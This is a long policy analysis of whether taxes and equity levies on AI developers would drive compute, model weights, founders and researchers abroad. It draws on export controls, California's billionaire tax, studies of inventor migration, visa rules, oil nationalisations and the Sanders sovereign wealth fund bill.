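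Many Chinese buyers seem to have preferred having the hardware in China, even illegally, so remote training was evidently an imperfect substitute for some of them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of the country's AI computing power, though its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes computing rented abroad. China also recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, considers this gap consistent with smuggling.

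Safety depends on who keeps control. A Shanghai company that trains a model in Malaysia still owns the model, and its managers and engineers still answer to the Chinese government. American courts and inspectors could likewise still reach an American developer that trained in Malaysia, although they might find it harder to examine the machines.

### What chip export controls can hold in place

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed most of the rental route. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure for chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly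 760 H100s. The Indonesian cluster would exceed it several times over. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

BIS had closed a related gap in May with guidance confirming that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate (law firm Crowell & Moring, 2026). Quartz (2026) reports that the question was whether Chinese AI companies had acquired Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

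The November rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). This exemption means that the current controls, which are meant to keep chips from China, would not stop an American developer from building in Brazil to avoid a tax.

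The export rules penalise a developer that tries to leave altogether. If a company moved its headquarters to Singapore, it would lose the exemption and need American permission for its chips there. The rules might therefore deter the departures that would matter most, while barely affecting decisions to place single sites abroad. It is less clear how officials would treat a company that moved its legal home abroad but kept its managers in San Francisco.

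American officials can tighten or loosen this hold as they like, and have recently done both. In January 2026 BIS began to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, with a cap of half the volume of that product sold for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). In July BIS approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without a licence, and the Emirates reaffirmed a promise to match their investment at home with investment in American AI infrastructure (BIS, *News and Updates*). A later administration could reverse this approval, so a ten-year site in the Gulf is worth somewhat less to a developer than the same site in Ohio.

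### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November 2026 President Trump said he would stop American companies from building data centres in other countries or impose a "tremendous tax" on those that did. He said China would otherwise take them all. Daly and Cooper report that he gave no details and said he had not yet told his officials. Bragg notes that only Congress can impose federal taxes, and that Trump did not say whether he would ask Congress to act or rely on powers he already has.

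The threat is hard to reconcile with his administration's Gulf policy, which had cleared the way for large shipments of chips to the region four months earlier. The threatened measure would also affect sites that exist to serve foreign customers. These are good reasons to doubt that it will become law in this form.

It still matters for the argument about levies because it shows how a government could block the easiest way to avoid one. An American tax on electricity or computing gives a company a reason to put its next site abroad only if the tax doesn't cover foreign sites. If Congress charged American companies the same amount on computing they own or rent in other countries, moving the machines would save no tax, and a company could avoid it only by changing its nationality. A tax only on building sites would be easier to avoid. In Abu Dhabi, an Emirati company was to build the site,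 so OpenAI could say that it had built nothing there.

A matching charge would make American developers pay more than foreign rivals for computing in other countries, including the computing they use to serve customers there. They might lose some of those customers to Chinese or European companies, which would be leakage even if no developer relocated.

### A model is a file

A model's weights are by far the most portable thing a developer has. They are the numbers that training produces, and together with a modest amount of code they are all anyone needs to run the model. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has about a trillion weights, which are public. At one byte each they fill a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send to another continent in under 15 minutes. American developers keep the sizes of their best models secret, but even a model ten times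 larger would take a couple of hours.

A copy of a model is worth much less than a laboratory. Someone who took a trillion-parameter model abroad could run it on a single server with eight high-end chips, but serving millions of customers would take a great many servers, whose chips would still be subject to American licences. The copy would also become outdated. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that technical leads do not last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. By the same reasoning, a company that left with its current model but without the people and machines to train the next one would lose most of its advantage within about a year.

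In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to control exports of model weights by issuing the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the destination (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and a November 2026 regulation removed the control on weights. The US now has no general licence requirement for moving a closed model abroad.

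The government can still act very quickly against a single company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, wherever that person was, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter followed reports that researchers had found a way round the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that on 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of trusted partners for Mythos, and that it lifted the restrictions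 on both models four days later.

The letter's legal basis is uncertain. Mayer Brown calls it novel to treat a model as a controlled item, and notes that BIS had long maintained that remote access to software is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers has sued to overturn the letter. But Anthropic complied at once, and a developer that planned to send its best model abroad to escape a levy would have to expect a similar letter before any court had ruled on the first. That prospect would strongly deter a developer from moving openly, but it would do little to stop one employee from taking a copy. Preventing that depends on the developer's own security.

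### Training data and copyright

Training data is nearly as easy to copy as weights. Fifteen trillion tokens of text, about what Meta used for its Llama 3 models in 2024, take up roughly 60 terabytes and would take about 13 hours to send over a 10-gigabit connection. Images and video take up far more space, which is why some data has been carried on drives in suitcases. Countries differ on whether a developer may legally copy the data.

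Japan has allowed companies to copy copyrighted works for data analysis since 2019, with some limits, and Singapore passed a similar exception in 2021. Developers in the United States rely on fair use, a flexible defence whose limits the courts are still working out. Britain's exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research. On paper, then, a commercial developer should prefer to train in Japan or Singapore rather than Britain.

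OpenAI used this difference in its 2025 submission to the British government's consultation on copyright and AI. The government preferred an exception that would let copyright owners opt out. OpenAI asked for a broad exception instead, arguing that opt-outs had proved hard to implement in the European Union and that Britain could attract AI investment by choosing the more permissive law. It also warned that strict duties to disclose training data could lead developers to give the British market a lower priority. This was a mild threat about location, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in making it.

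Little evidence suggests that copyright law decides where frontier developers settle. Neither Tokyo nor Singapore has become a centre of frontier training, despite years of favourable law. Google DeepMind has kept its headquarters in London, where the law is among the least favourable, because its researchers can train models on Google's machines in the United States. The comparison is weakened by fair use, which has so far given American developers little reason to leave. If US courts narrowed fair use sharply, Japan's copyright exception would become more attractive, and developers could move the copying and training there without moving their researchers.

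Whether that would help depends on what the law in the customer's country covers. In November 2025 the High Court in London decided a case that the picture agency Getty Images had brought against Stability AI, a British developer of image models. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any training had taken place in Britain. The court held that the model was not an infringing copy, so bringing it into the country did not break the law against importing such copies. On this reading, a developer can avoid British copyright law on training by training its model elsewhere, and still sell the model in Britain.

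European Union law is harder to avoid. Under the AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the Union must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. According to the Act's preamble, this applies wherever the model was trained. The Union's privacy law also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in Europe. In June 2024, Meta postponed training its models on Europeans' public posts after a request from the Irish regulator, and it began only in 2025. Using a data centre in Texas would not have exempted Meta from the privacy law.

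## Would researchers and founders leave?

A laboratory in San Francisco can use a data centre in Abu Dhabi, so the laboratory itself moves only if its people do. Founders and large investors, who hold most of their wealth in shares, respond to taxes on wealth and capital gains. Researchers respond to their after-tax pay and to whether a country will let them work there. The laboratory can't do much without its researchers, but nothing there has to change when an owner moves to another state.

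### California's billionaire tax

The best recent evidence on owners comes from California. In October 2025 a health-care workers' union filed a proposal for a one-time tax of 5 per cent on the net worth of the state's billionaires, mainly to replace federal health funding. It became Proposition 40 on the November 2026 ballot. The tax would have covered worldwide wealth, apart from directly owned property and most pensions. It would have applied to billionaires who lived in California on 1 January 2026, so those who wanted to avoid it had only weeks to move after the union filed the proposal.

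California voters rejected the billionaire tax, with 52.9 per cent against in a nearly final count (Newsweek, *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide*, 2026). San Francisco, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, voted in favour (Ma, *Voters in Silicon Valley rejected the billionaire wealth tax*, 2026). Voters also passed Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets (Hong, *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*, 2026).

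The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, counted six publicly known departures from California before the tax's cutoff, which removed $536 billion, or nearly 30 per cent of the taxable wealth. Munis (2026), in *Only 6 billionaires left California over its proposed wealth tax*, names them as Google's founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the investor Peter Thiel, the car-loan magnate Don Hankey, the former Uber chief executive Travis Kalanick and the film director Steven Spielberg. Spielberg's representative said he had long planned to move closer to his family. Page and Brin, neither of whom still runs Google, account for almost all of the wealth removed, since by Munis's figures they would have paid about $25 billion of the six men's $27 billion in tax.

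### Why the revenue estimates differ so much

*The Net Present Value of the California Billionaire Tax Act* (Jaros and Rauh, 2026), the latest version of the Hoover study, estimates that the tax would have raised about $30 billion and left the state $38.9 billion worse off in the long run. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) estimates that it could have raised about $100 billion, with only minor losses of other revenue. Saez was an unpaid adviser on the design of the tax.

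Part of the gap comes from different assumptions about who left in time. Boll and colleagues take the billionaires' $2.3 trillion, apply the 5 per cent rate and subtract a tenth for avoidance, which gives $104 billion. They doubt that many of the leavers had stopped being residents, because California's test is strict and people can rarely cut their personal and business ties in a few weeks. If Page, Thiel, Hankey and Kalanick did end their residency in time, the estimate falls to $89 billion. Jaros and Rauh count all the publicly confirmed leavers as non-residents, and they reduce the rest of their estimate for the risk that courts would strike the tax down. Voters have since rejected the tax, so no court will settle either question.

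The larger disagreement is about how long the losses last. A billionaire who leaves stops paying California income tax, and Jaros and Rauh assume that the state loses this money permanently. *Billionaires fleeing California* (Lin, 2026) reports that they estimate the loss at $1 billion to $3.5 billion a year. Over an unlimited future, that adds up to roughly $69 billion in today's money, more than twice what the tax would have raised. If the losses lasted only five years, they would total at most about $17.5 billion, and California would have gained even on the Hoover revenue estimate.

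Boll and colleagues argue that a permanent response to a one-time tax makes no economic sense. Anyone who left after 1 January 2026 would still have owed the tax, so they must have feared another one. If no other tax came, some would return and newly rich residents would replace the rest. Boll and colleagues also think the annual loss is much smaller, because the very richest pay little income tax. Page and Brin owed no California income tax on their Google wealth in 2019, 2020 or 2023, since they sold no shares and received no dividends.

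Jaros and Rauh doubt that the tax would have remained a one-time measure. *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*, an essay on their first version, points out that the measure would have permanently removed a cap in the state constitution on taxes of this kind, and that California introduced its top income-tax rates as a temporary measure in 2012 and later extended them. Croucher (2026) notes in *California’s Proposition 40 fell victim to the Billionaires Paradox* that voters made those higher rates permanent on the same ballot on which they rejected Proposition 40. The union's campaign has talked of trying again in 2028, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026).

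So billionaires had good reason to fear more taxes. But Jaros and Rauh count the departures that later taxes would cause without counting the revenue those taxes would raise. Boll and colleagues have the better argument on this point, and it would be stronger still if Page and Brin move back now that the threat has receded.

But some very rich people do move to avoid taxes. Boll and colleagues cite studies of Spain and Switzerland, where regions set their own wealth taxes. An extra percentage point of annual wealth tax reduced taxable wealth there by about 10 per cent because people moved, although some Spaniards only pretended to move by claiming to live in a second home. In the United States, a state's estate tax reduced the number of billionaires who died there by 35 per cent. Younger billionaires responded less, probably because they were still running companies.

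A federal tax is much harder to escape than a Californian one. Brin only had to move to Lake Tahoe to leave California's tax system, but American citizens owe federal tax wherever they live. If they give up their citizenship, they owe tax on all their unrealised gains, currently at 23.8 per cent. A founder with $10 billion of shares that cost almost nothing would owe nearly $2.4 billion.

### Google stayed when its founders left

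No frontier developer appears to have moved its laboratory because an owner left California. Fox Business' *Google co-founder rips California billionaire tax* cites a New York Times report that Brin moved to the Nevada side of Lake Tahoe but spends every other week at Google's headquarters, which is still in California. Page moved business entities rather than engineers. Fortune (2026) reports that his family office was incorporated in Delaware in December 2025. The closest case of a company following its owner is David Sacks' investment firm, Craft Ventures, which Munis says moved to Austin, but it invests in technology companies and doesn't train frontier models.

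California's tax law gives an owner who leaves the state little reason to move the company too. The state taxes a company's profits based on its sales to Californians, as Boll and colleagues explain, so Google's bill is the same wherever Brin lives. The wealth tax would have depended on where the owner lived, not where the company operated.

Mark Zuckerberg's case shows how closely a working chief executive is tied to the company. Munis wrote in March 2026 that he had reportedly left California, but Boll and colleagues still considered him a resident because he was running Meta from Silicon Valley. In September he told Meta's board that he was considering selling his Palo Alto home. In October the company agreed to give him non-voting shares, some of which he could sell to pay the tax without losing control. In return he promised to stay for eight years. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg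 makes deal with Meta to help him pay billionaire tax* (2026), he can still leave if "material unforeseen circumstances" make it advisable.

The promise also requires Zuckerberg to live in California or wherever Meta has its headquarters, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta strikes deal to keep Zuckerberg in California after wealth tax concerns* (2026). If Meta moved to Texas, he could go too. But the deal shows that Meta valued having him near its headquarters and preferred adjusting his shares to moving the company. Bove's *Even if every California billionaire left tomorrow, it would take 25 years* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he would stay even if the tax passed.

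Rauh has argued that the tax would drive jobs and investment out of California for years. The Hoover study doesn't test this, because it measures tax revenue and leaves out effects on business activity. Boll and colleagues offer some evidence against it. Californian companies received 48 per cent of American start-up investment on average from 2006 to 2024, 60 per cent in 2025 and 82 per cent in the first half of 2026, when the tax was already a serious possibility. Most of that jump came from a few AI companies, mainly Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is weak evidence about ordinary start-ups, but it does show that investors were willing to put very large sums into frontier developers in a state that might soon tax their founders.

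New companies might be more sensitive to taxes than established ones. Sataua (2026), in *California wants to tax billionaires*, describes a 23-year-old founder in Ohio who says the proposal helped persuade him not to move to San Francisco. One founder is weak evidence, and he was a millionaire, so the tax wouldn't have applied to him. But he had no laboratory to leave behind, and a state could lose many founders like him without anyone noticing, because they would never have lived there. The tax also never took effect, so the Californian case can't show what founders would do after paying it.

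### How researchers respond to income tax

Economists have studied scientists and inventors for longer than AI researchers, mostly by tracking the addresses on their patents. They usually report an elasticity, which measures how much the number living in a place changes with the share of income they keep. If the top tax rate rises from 40 to 46 per cent, that share falls from 60 to 54 per cent, or by a tenth. With an elasticity of 1, the number living there would then fall by about 10 per cent.

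*Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stefanie Stantcheva, 2016) follows inventors across eight rich countries from 1977 and compares the country each one chose with what they could probably have earned after tax in the others. Among the top 1 per cent of inventors, the elasticity was about 1 for foreigners and 0.03 for those working in their own country. A country with 1,000 of each would lose about 100 foreign inventors and three of its own after the tax rise above.

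The same study found that inventors at multinational companies responded more to taxes, presumably because they could change country without changing employer. Researchers at Google DeepMind may have that option, since it has large teams in both London and California. Inventors responded less to a country's taxes when their company did more of its research there, so US taxes might have less effect on researchers at a developer that does most of its research in San Francisco.

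American scientists move between states more readily. *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson, 2017) tracks scientists in the top 5 per cent by number of patents from 1976 to 2010, and compares moves between pairs of states before and after their taxes changed. The elasticity was 1.8 for personal income tax, but this measures the change in the number of people moving, not in a state's whole population of scientists. If 100 star scientists a year would have moved from one state to another, a 10 per cent increase in the destination's relative after-tax pay would raise that to about 118. The effect starts small and grows for as long as the tax difference lasts.

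In 1991 Denmark introduced a tax scheme that let highly paid foreigners who moved there pay a low flat rate for three years instead of a top rate of around 60 per cent. *Migration and Wage Effects of Taxing Top Earners* (Henrik Kleven, Camille Landais, Emmanuel Saez and Esben Schultz, 2014) compares foreigners earning just above the qualifying salary with those earning just below it. The number above the line doubled relative to the number below.

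| People studied | Tax | Elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1% of inventors, working abroad | Top income-tax rate | About 1 |
| Top 1% of inventors, working in their own country | Top income-tax rate | 0.03 |
| Highly paid foreigners in Denmark | Special flat rate | 1.5 to 2 |
| Foreign footballers in Europe | Top income-tax rate | About 1 |
| Footballers in their own country | Top income-tax rate | 0.15 |
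| Star scientists moving between US states | State personal income tax | 1.8 (flow of movers) |
| Star scientists moving between US states | State corporate tax | 1.9 (flow of movers) |

The figures for footballers come from an earlier study by Kleven, Landais and Saez (2013), *Taxation and International Migration of Superstars*.

Foreigners respond more for several reasons. They have already been willing to compare countries and move, and they are less likely to have parents nearby or a partner with a local career. Special tax schemes are usually open only to newcomers. In the United States, a foreign researcher on a work visa can generally leave the federal tax system by leaving the country, while an American remains subject to it abroad. Part of the difference is also arithmetic. If a country has 1,000 inventors of its own and 50 from abroad, ten departures are 1 per cent of the first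 group and 20 per cent of the second.

### A tax on the company is a weak reason for staff to go

All but one of these results concern taxes that people pay on their own income, whereas most AI levies would fall on the developer. A levy on the developer would affect a researcher's finances only if the company cut pay or its shares lost value. Suppose the federal tax on profits rose from 21 to 31 per cent. A developer would keep $69 of every $100 in pre-tax profit instead of $79, so its shares might be worth about 13 per cent less. A researcher who receives half of each year's pay in shares would be about 6 per cent worse off. If researchers responded as the elasticities for top inventors predict, the United States would lose about 6 per cent of its foreign stars and 0.2 per cent of its American ones.

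That probably overstates the loss. The developer could grant more shares to the people it most wants to keep. Shares a researcher already owns have lost their value whether the researcher stays or leaves, and those who leave usually forfeit shares they haven't yet earned. An equity tax would also dilute employees' holdings, but moving to London wouldn't undo that. If a levy covered only the largest developers, a dissatisfied researcher could avoid its effects by joining a smaller company nearby.

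The corporate tax is the exception in the table. Moretti and Wilson found that it moved star scientists as much as personal tax did, although scientists don't pay it. It affected scientists working for companies but not those in universities or government. The most likely explanation is that companies put their research jobs where profits are taxed less, and the scientists went to the jobs. A levy on developers could therefore move researchers even if it left their pay unchanged. However, these scientists were moving between American states, which doesn't require a visa.

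Companies also open offices where the people they want to hire already live. In late 2024 OpenAI opened an office in Zurich around three researchers it had hired from Google DeepMind's office there, and in 2025 Meta hired all three away. Frontier research could spread abroad this way, one team at a time, without any company announcing that it was leaving.

### Visas matter more than tax rates

A higher tax makes a job in San Francisco somewhat less attractive to a foreign researcher. Without a visa, the researcher can't take the job at all. Britta Glennon (2024), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, examined what American multinationals do in that situation. Most of their skilled foreign staff come on the H-1B visa, which has an annual limit. Glennon used two sources of variation:

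- the fall in the limit from 195,000 to 65,000 for the 2004 fiscal year, which hurt companies that relied heavily on the visa more than others;
- the lotteries of 2007 and 2008, in which chance decided which companies got the workers they had applied for.

In both cases, companies that lost visas hired more people at their foreign subsidiaries, especially in Canada, India and China. They added about 0.4 jobs abroad for every rejected visa, and the most international companies added about 0.9. This evidence is unusually strong because a company's luck in the visa lottery is unrelated to its other reasons for expanding abroad. The evidence covers ordinary skilled workers rather than leading AI researchers, who can sometimes use the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, which has no annual limit.

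In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States, initially for one year. Employers had previously paid a few thousand dollars. The payment resembles a tax on hiring immigrants to work in the United States, and a developer can avoid it by employing the same person in London or Toronto. Spread over the visa's first three years, it comes to about $33,000 a year, or 3 per cent of the pay of a researcher who earns $1 million. Frontier developers can afford that for their best candidates, but universities and small start-ups would find it much harder. The government later confirmed that foreign students already in the country could usually switch to an H-1B without the payment, which protects the route that many AI researchers take.

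Other countries compete for the people whom American immigration rules discourage. In July 2023 Canada offered work permits to 10,000 H-1B holders in the United States, and applicants filled all the places within two days. Not all of them moved, but the speed suggests that many skilled immigrants wanted an alternative. Canada's budget of November 2025 promised H-1B holders a faster route into the country.

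Immigration matters a lot to AI because many AI researchers are immigrants. The think tank MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) studied roughly the top fifth of authors with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

| Top-tier AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 18% |
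| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |

At American institutions, 38 per cent of the researchers had a first degree from China and 37 per cent had one from the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and frontier developers now publish little, so conference papers leave out much of their work. Still, a large part of the American research workforce comes from abroad, and this group responds most to taxes and depends most on visas.

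The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025 (*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, 2025). They stayed through severe political tension and a long wait for permanent residence, so a modest tax on their employers seems unlikely to make many of them leave.

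The supply of newcomers is less secure. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston (2025) traced about 200 researchers behind DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. A talented graduate in Beijing no longer has to emigrate to work on frontier models. China's growing share in the table therefore partly reflects people who never left China, rather than people who left the United States over taxes.

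Security rules could drive away foreign staff faster than taxes or visa fees. In June 2026, a Commerce Department letter briefly barred Anthropic's foreign employees from accessing the company's strongest models. A permanent ban would prevent many researchers from doing their jobs in San Francisco, whatever they earned.

### When a state stops researchers from leaving

China has gone furthest in trying to keep AI researchers at home. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Soon afterwards The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports and couldn't travel abroad freely.

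Moving a company's headquarters abroad may not put its founders beyond their home government's reach. For example, Manus, a Chinese-founded company that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed at the end of that year to sell itself to Meta. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two visiting Manus founders from leaving the country while officials reviewed the sale.

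These measures are meant to keep knowledge from a rival and have nothing to do with tax. They show that a determined government can stop people from leaving even after their company has gone. They also give Chinese researchers in California a good reason not to return if they expect to lose their passports when they do.

The United States couldn't easily copy the passport controls, because its courts protect citizens' freedom to travel, but it can restrict the work they do. In October 2022 it required Americans, wherever they lived, to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and some engineers and executives stopped that work within days. Under a similar rule for frontier AI, a researcher could move to Abu Dhabi but would need permission to train models there. The rule would bind American citizens and permanent residents, but not foreign researchers on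 temporary visas, who are the most likely to leave.

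## Is taking ownership different from taxing?

A government that taxes computing or profits gives a developer a reason to move them elsewhere. But if the government owns half of a company, it still owns half of the laboratory after a move from San Francisco to Abu Dhabi, so the other owners recover nothing by moving. An equity tax, which a company pays in newly issued shares, should therefore drive away less work than an annual tax that costs the owners the same amount. Whether it does depends mostly on what owners expect the government to do next.

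### A levy that nobody expected

Suppose a government took half the shares of every AI developer without warning, and everyone was sure it would never do so again. The owners would be poorer, but they would have no new reason to move. If a business was worth 130 at home and 100 abroad, the private owners' half would now be worth 65 at home and 50 abroad, so they would still do best by staying.

Governments can seldom take wealth by surprise. *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice* (Eichengreen, 1990) examines one-time taxes on wealth, many in Europe after the First World War. Most raised little, because the political debate lasted so long that owners had time to move or hide their wealth. The main success was in Japan after the Second World War, where the American occupation left little room for debate.

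Owners also have reason to expect a second levy. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Before a factory exists, a government does best by promising its owners low taxes. Once the factory is built, the government can tax it heavily without losing it, so it does better by breaking the promise. Investors foresee this and build less. Economists call this time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott used patents as an example. Once an invention exists, the public would gain from cancelling its patent, but then few people would fund the next invention.

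Even a small risk of another levy can raise the return investors require. If they see a 4 per cent chance each year of a levy that takes half of what they own, they expect to lose an average of 2 per cent a year, so a project that used to need a return of 10 per cent now needs about 12. Building in Brazil wouldn't protect an American company from this risk, because the US government would take half of the whole company, including its Brazilian sites. Having a foreign parent company might protect it. Fear of a second levy therefore discourages investment in American developers wherever they build, and favours companies that were never American.

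The speed of AI investment gives governments a reason not to seize AI developers' assets. Companies have yet to build most of the machines that will exist in two years, so a government that seizes the existing ones risks losing much larger future investment. This reason would weaken if growth slowed, because the government would have less investment to lose.

### What happened after oil and mining nationalisations

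Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist, described the same problem between foreign companies and host governments in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), calling it the obsolescing bargain. A mining company can demand generous terms before it invests, because the government needs its money and expertise. Once the company has spent the money, it can't move the mine, and local staff are learning to run it. The government then demands better terms or takes the mine.

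In *Foreign Enterprise and Forced Divestment in LDCs* (1980), Stephen Kobrin counted more than 1,500 companies that governments in 76 developing countries had forced foreign owners to give up between 1960 and 1976. Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin, who also studied later cases, found in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011) that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. Soaring AI valuations create a similar temptation, although American courts and voters can restrain a government far more than those in most of the countries studied could.

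The risk of losing ownership also affects investment before any assets are taken. *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (Bohn and Deacon, 2000) found that countries with less secure ownership drilled less for oil and extracted it more slowly. But they cut down their forests faster, because logging needs little investment and an insecure owner gains most by cutting quickly. Building data centres is much more like drilling for oil, since investors spend the money years before they recover it.

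Output has varied widely after nationalisations. Chile took over its large copper mines in 1971 and paid their American owners little or nothing at the time. National copper output held up over the next two years. Foreign companies later invested heavily in new Chilean mines, but only after a different government had compensated the old owners and offered investors better terms.

Venezuela fared far worse. In 2007 it required foreign companies in its Orinoco heavy-oil projects to accept a state stake of at least 60 per cent. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips left, while Chevron, Total and others stayed as minority partners. The country's oil production fell from well over two million barrels a day at the time to about half a million in 2020. Mismanagement, low prices and American sanctions caused much of that collapse, so the 2007 takeover explains at most part of it.

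A government that seizes a company may also have to give up some tax revenue to bring investors back. Argentina seized 51 per cent of the oil company YPF from its Spanish owner, Repsol, in 2012. Chevron agreed to invest with YPF the following year, after the government had promised large investors that they could export a fifth of their output without paying export tax.

Norway's experience suggests that the size of the state's share matters less than its timing. From 1972 the state took 50 per cent of each new oil licence, and foreign companies still came. They knew the terms before they spent anything, and the state later paid its share of development costs. A government that wants half of an AI industry could similarly set terms in advance for a half share in future projects, but this would raise much less money than taking a half share in existing companies.

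### Where the comparison with oil fails

A government that owns an oilfield can still lose the people who know how to run it. In early 2003, after a strike, Venezuela's government dismissed about 18,000 employees of the state oil company. Former executives of that company later ran Pacific Rubiales, an oil producer in neighbouring Colombia, and Colombia's output roughly doubled between 2005 and 2013. Better security and more generous contracts also contributed to the increase.

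AI researchers can easily resign if a government takes ownership of their company. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board reinstated him within five days. A government with half of OpenAI's shares would have had little more power to keep those employees, because California law doesn't let companies stop staff from joining a competitor.

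That makes a laboratory a much worse target for expropriation than a mine. But the researchers might not go abroad. OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave because Microsoft, another American company, had the chips and money to employ them the next day. A team that left for another country would need a backer with similar resources, and the American government would have to be willing to license the chips.

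Technology also changes faster in AI than in mining. In Vernon's account, the company loses bargaining power because the host government eventually learns to do without it. If a state seized a frontier developer and the staff left, the models would soon be out of date. Data centres fit Vernon's account better, because a half-finished campus in Texas can't move and other companies can run it.

### What the Sanders bill would take

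Senator Sanders published his plan for a levy in *The New York Times* on 1 June 2026 and introduced it in the U.S. Senate as the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) on 18 June. The bill would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" covers developing, distributing or selling any model that took at least 10^25 operations to train, a threshold the Treasury would adjust every year as training methods improve. The levy would not apply to a laboratory that sold nothing, even if its research were advanced.

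The levy is payable only in new shares. A company worth $1.75 trillion, with a billion shares at $1,750 each, would have to issue a billion new shares to the Treasury rather than hand over 500 million existing ones, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains with a smaller example. With the same value split among two billion shares, each would be worth $875, and the private owners' total holding would fall from $1.75 trillion to $875 billion. A company that underpaid would owe 60 per cent instead of 50.

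The Treasury would receive shares of every class in proportion, so founders couldn't keep control through a special class with extra votes. With exactly half the votes, the government could block anything that needs a majority, and it would need the support of only one small shareholder to win a vote. A seven-member commission would cast the government's votes. The president would choose its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would also appoint as many directors to each board as the government's shares allowed. Those directors could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment above profit, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it.

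AI companies with other businesses would have to separate the two within 90 days of enactment. Alphabet, Google's parent, would have to split Google DeepMind and its AI data centres from search and advertising. AT&T had two years to carry out its break-up in the 1980s, so 90 days looks unrealistic. The levy would also take effect 90 days after enactment, so it would fall on any company that was still separating.

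### The levy on later shares

The bill would charge the levy again whenever a company issued more shares, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. For every new share that went to an investor or employee, the Treasury would get one free. This would keep the government's stake at half and, unlike the original levy, would affect future decisions.

Suppose an employee at the $1.75 trillion company is due to receive 1,000 shares next year. The grant was worth $1.75 million before the law and is now worth $875,000. When the company delivers the shares, it must also issue 1,000 to the Treasury, even if it promised the grant before the law existed. To make up the employee's loss, it would have to deliver 2,000 shares to the employee and issue another 2,000 to the Treasury.

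Paying staff in shares would also cost private shareholders more than paying them in cash. If the company pays someone $1.75 million in cash, the Treasury, which owns half the company, bears half the cost. If it pays the same amount in shares, the Treasury gets free matching shares to keep its stake at half, so the private shareholders bear the whole cost. That favours companies with plenty of cash, such as Alphabet, over developers that are still losing money.

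The effect on fundraising is worse. Suppose the same company, after paying the levy, raises $100 billion by selling shares, and its value rises by the same amount, to $1.85 trillion.

| Who owns it | Before raising the money | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treasury | $875 billion | $925 billion |
| New investors | – | $100 billion |
| Earlier private shareholders | $875 billion | $825 billion |

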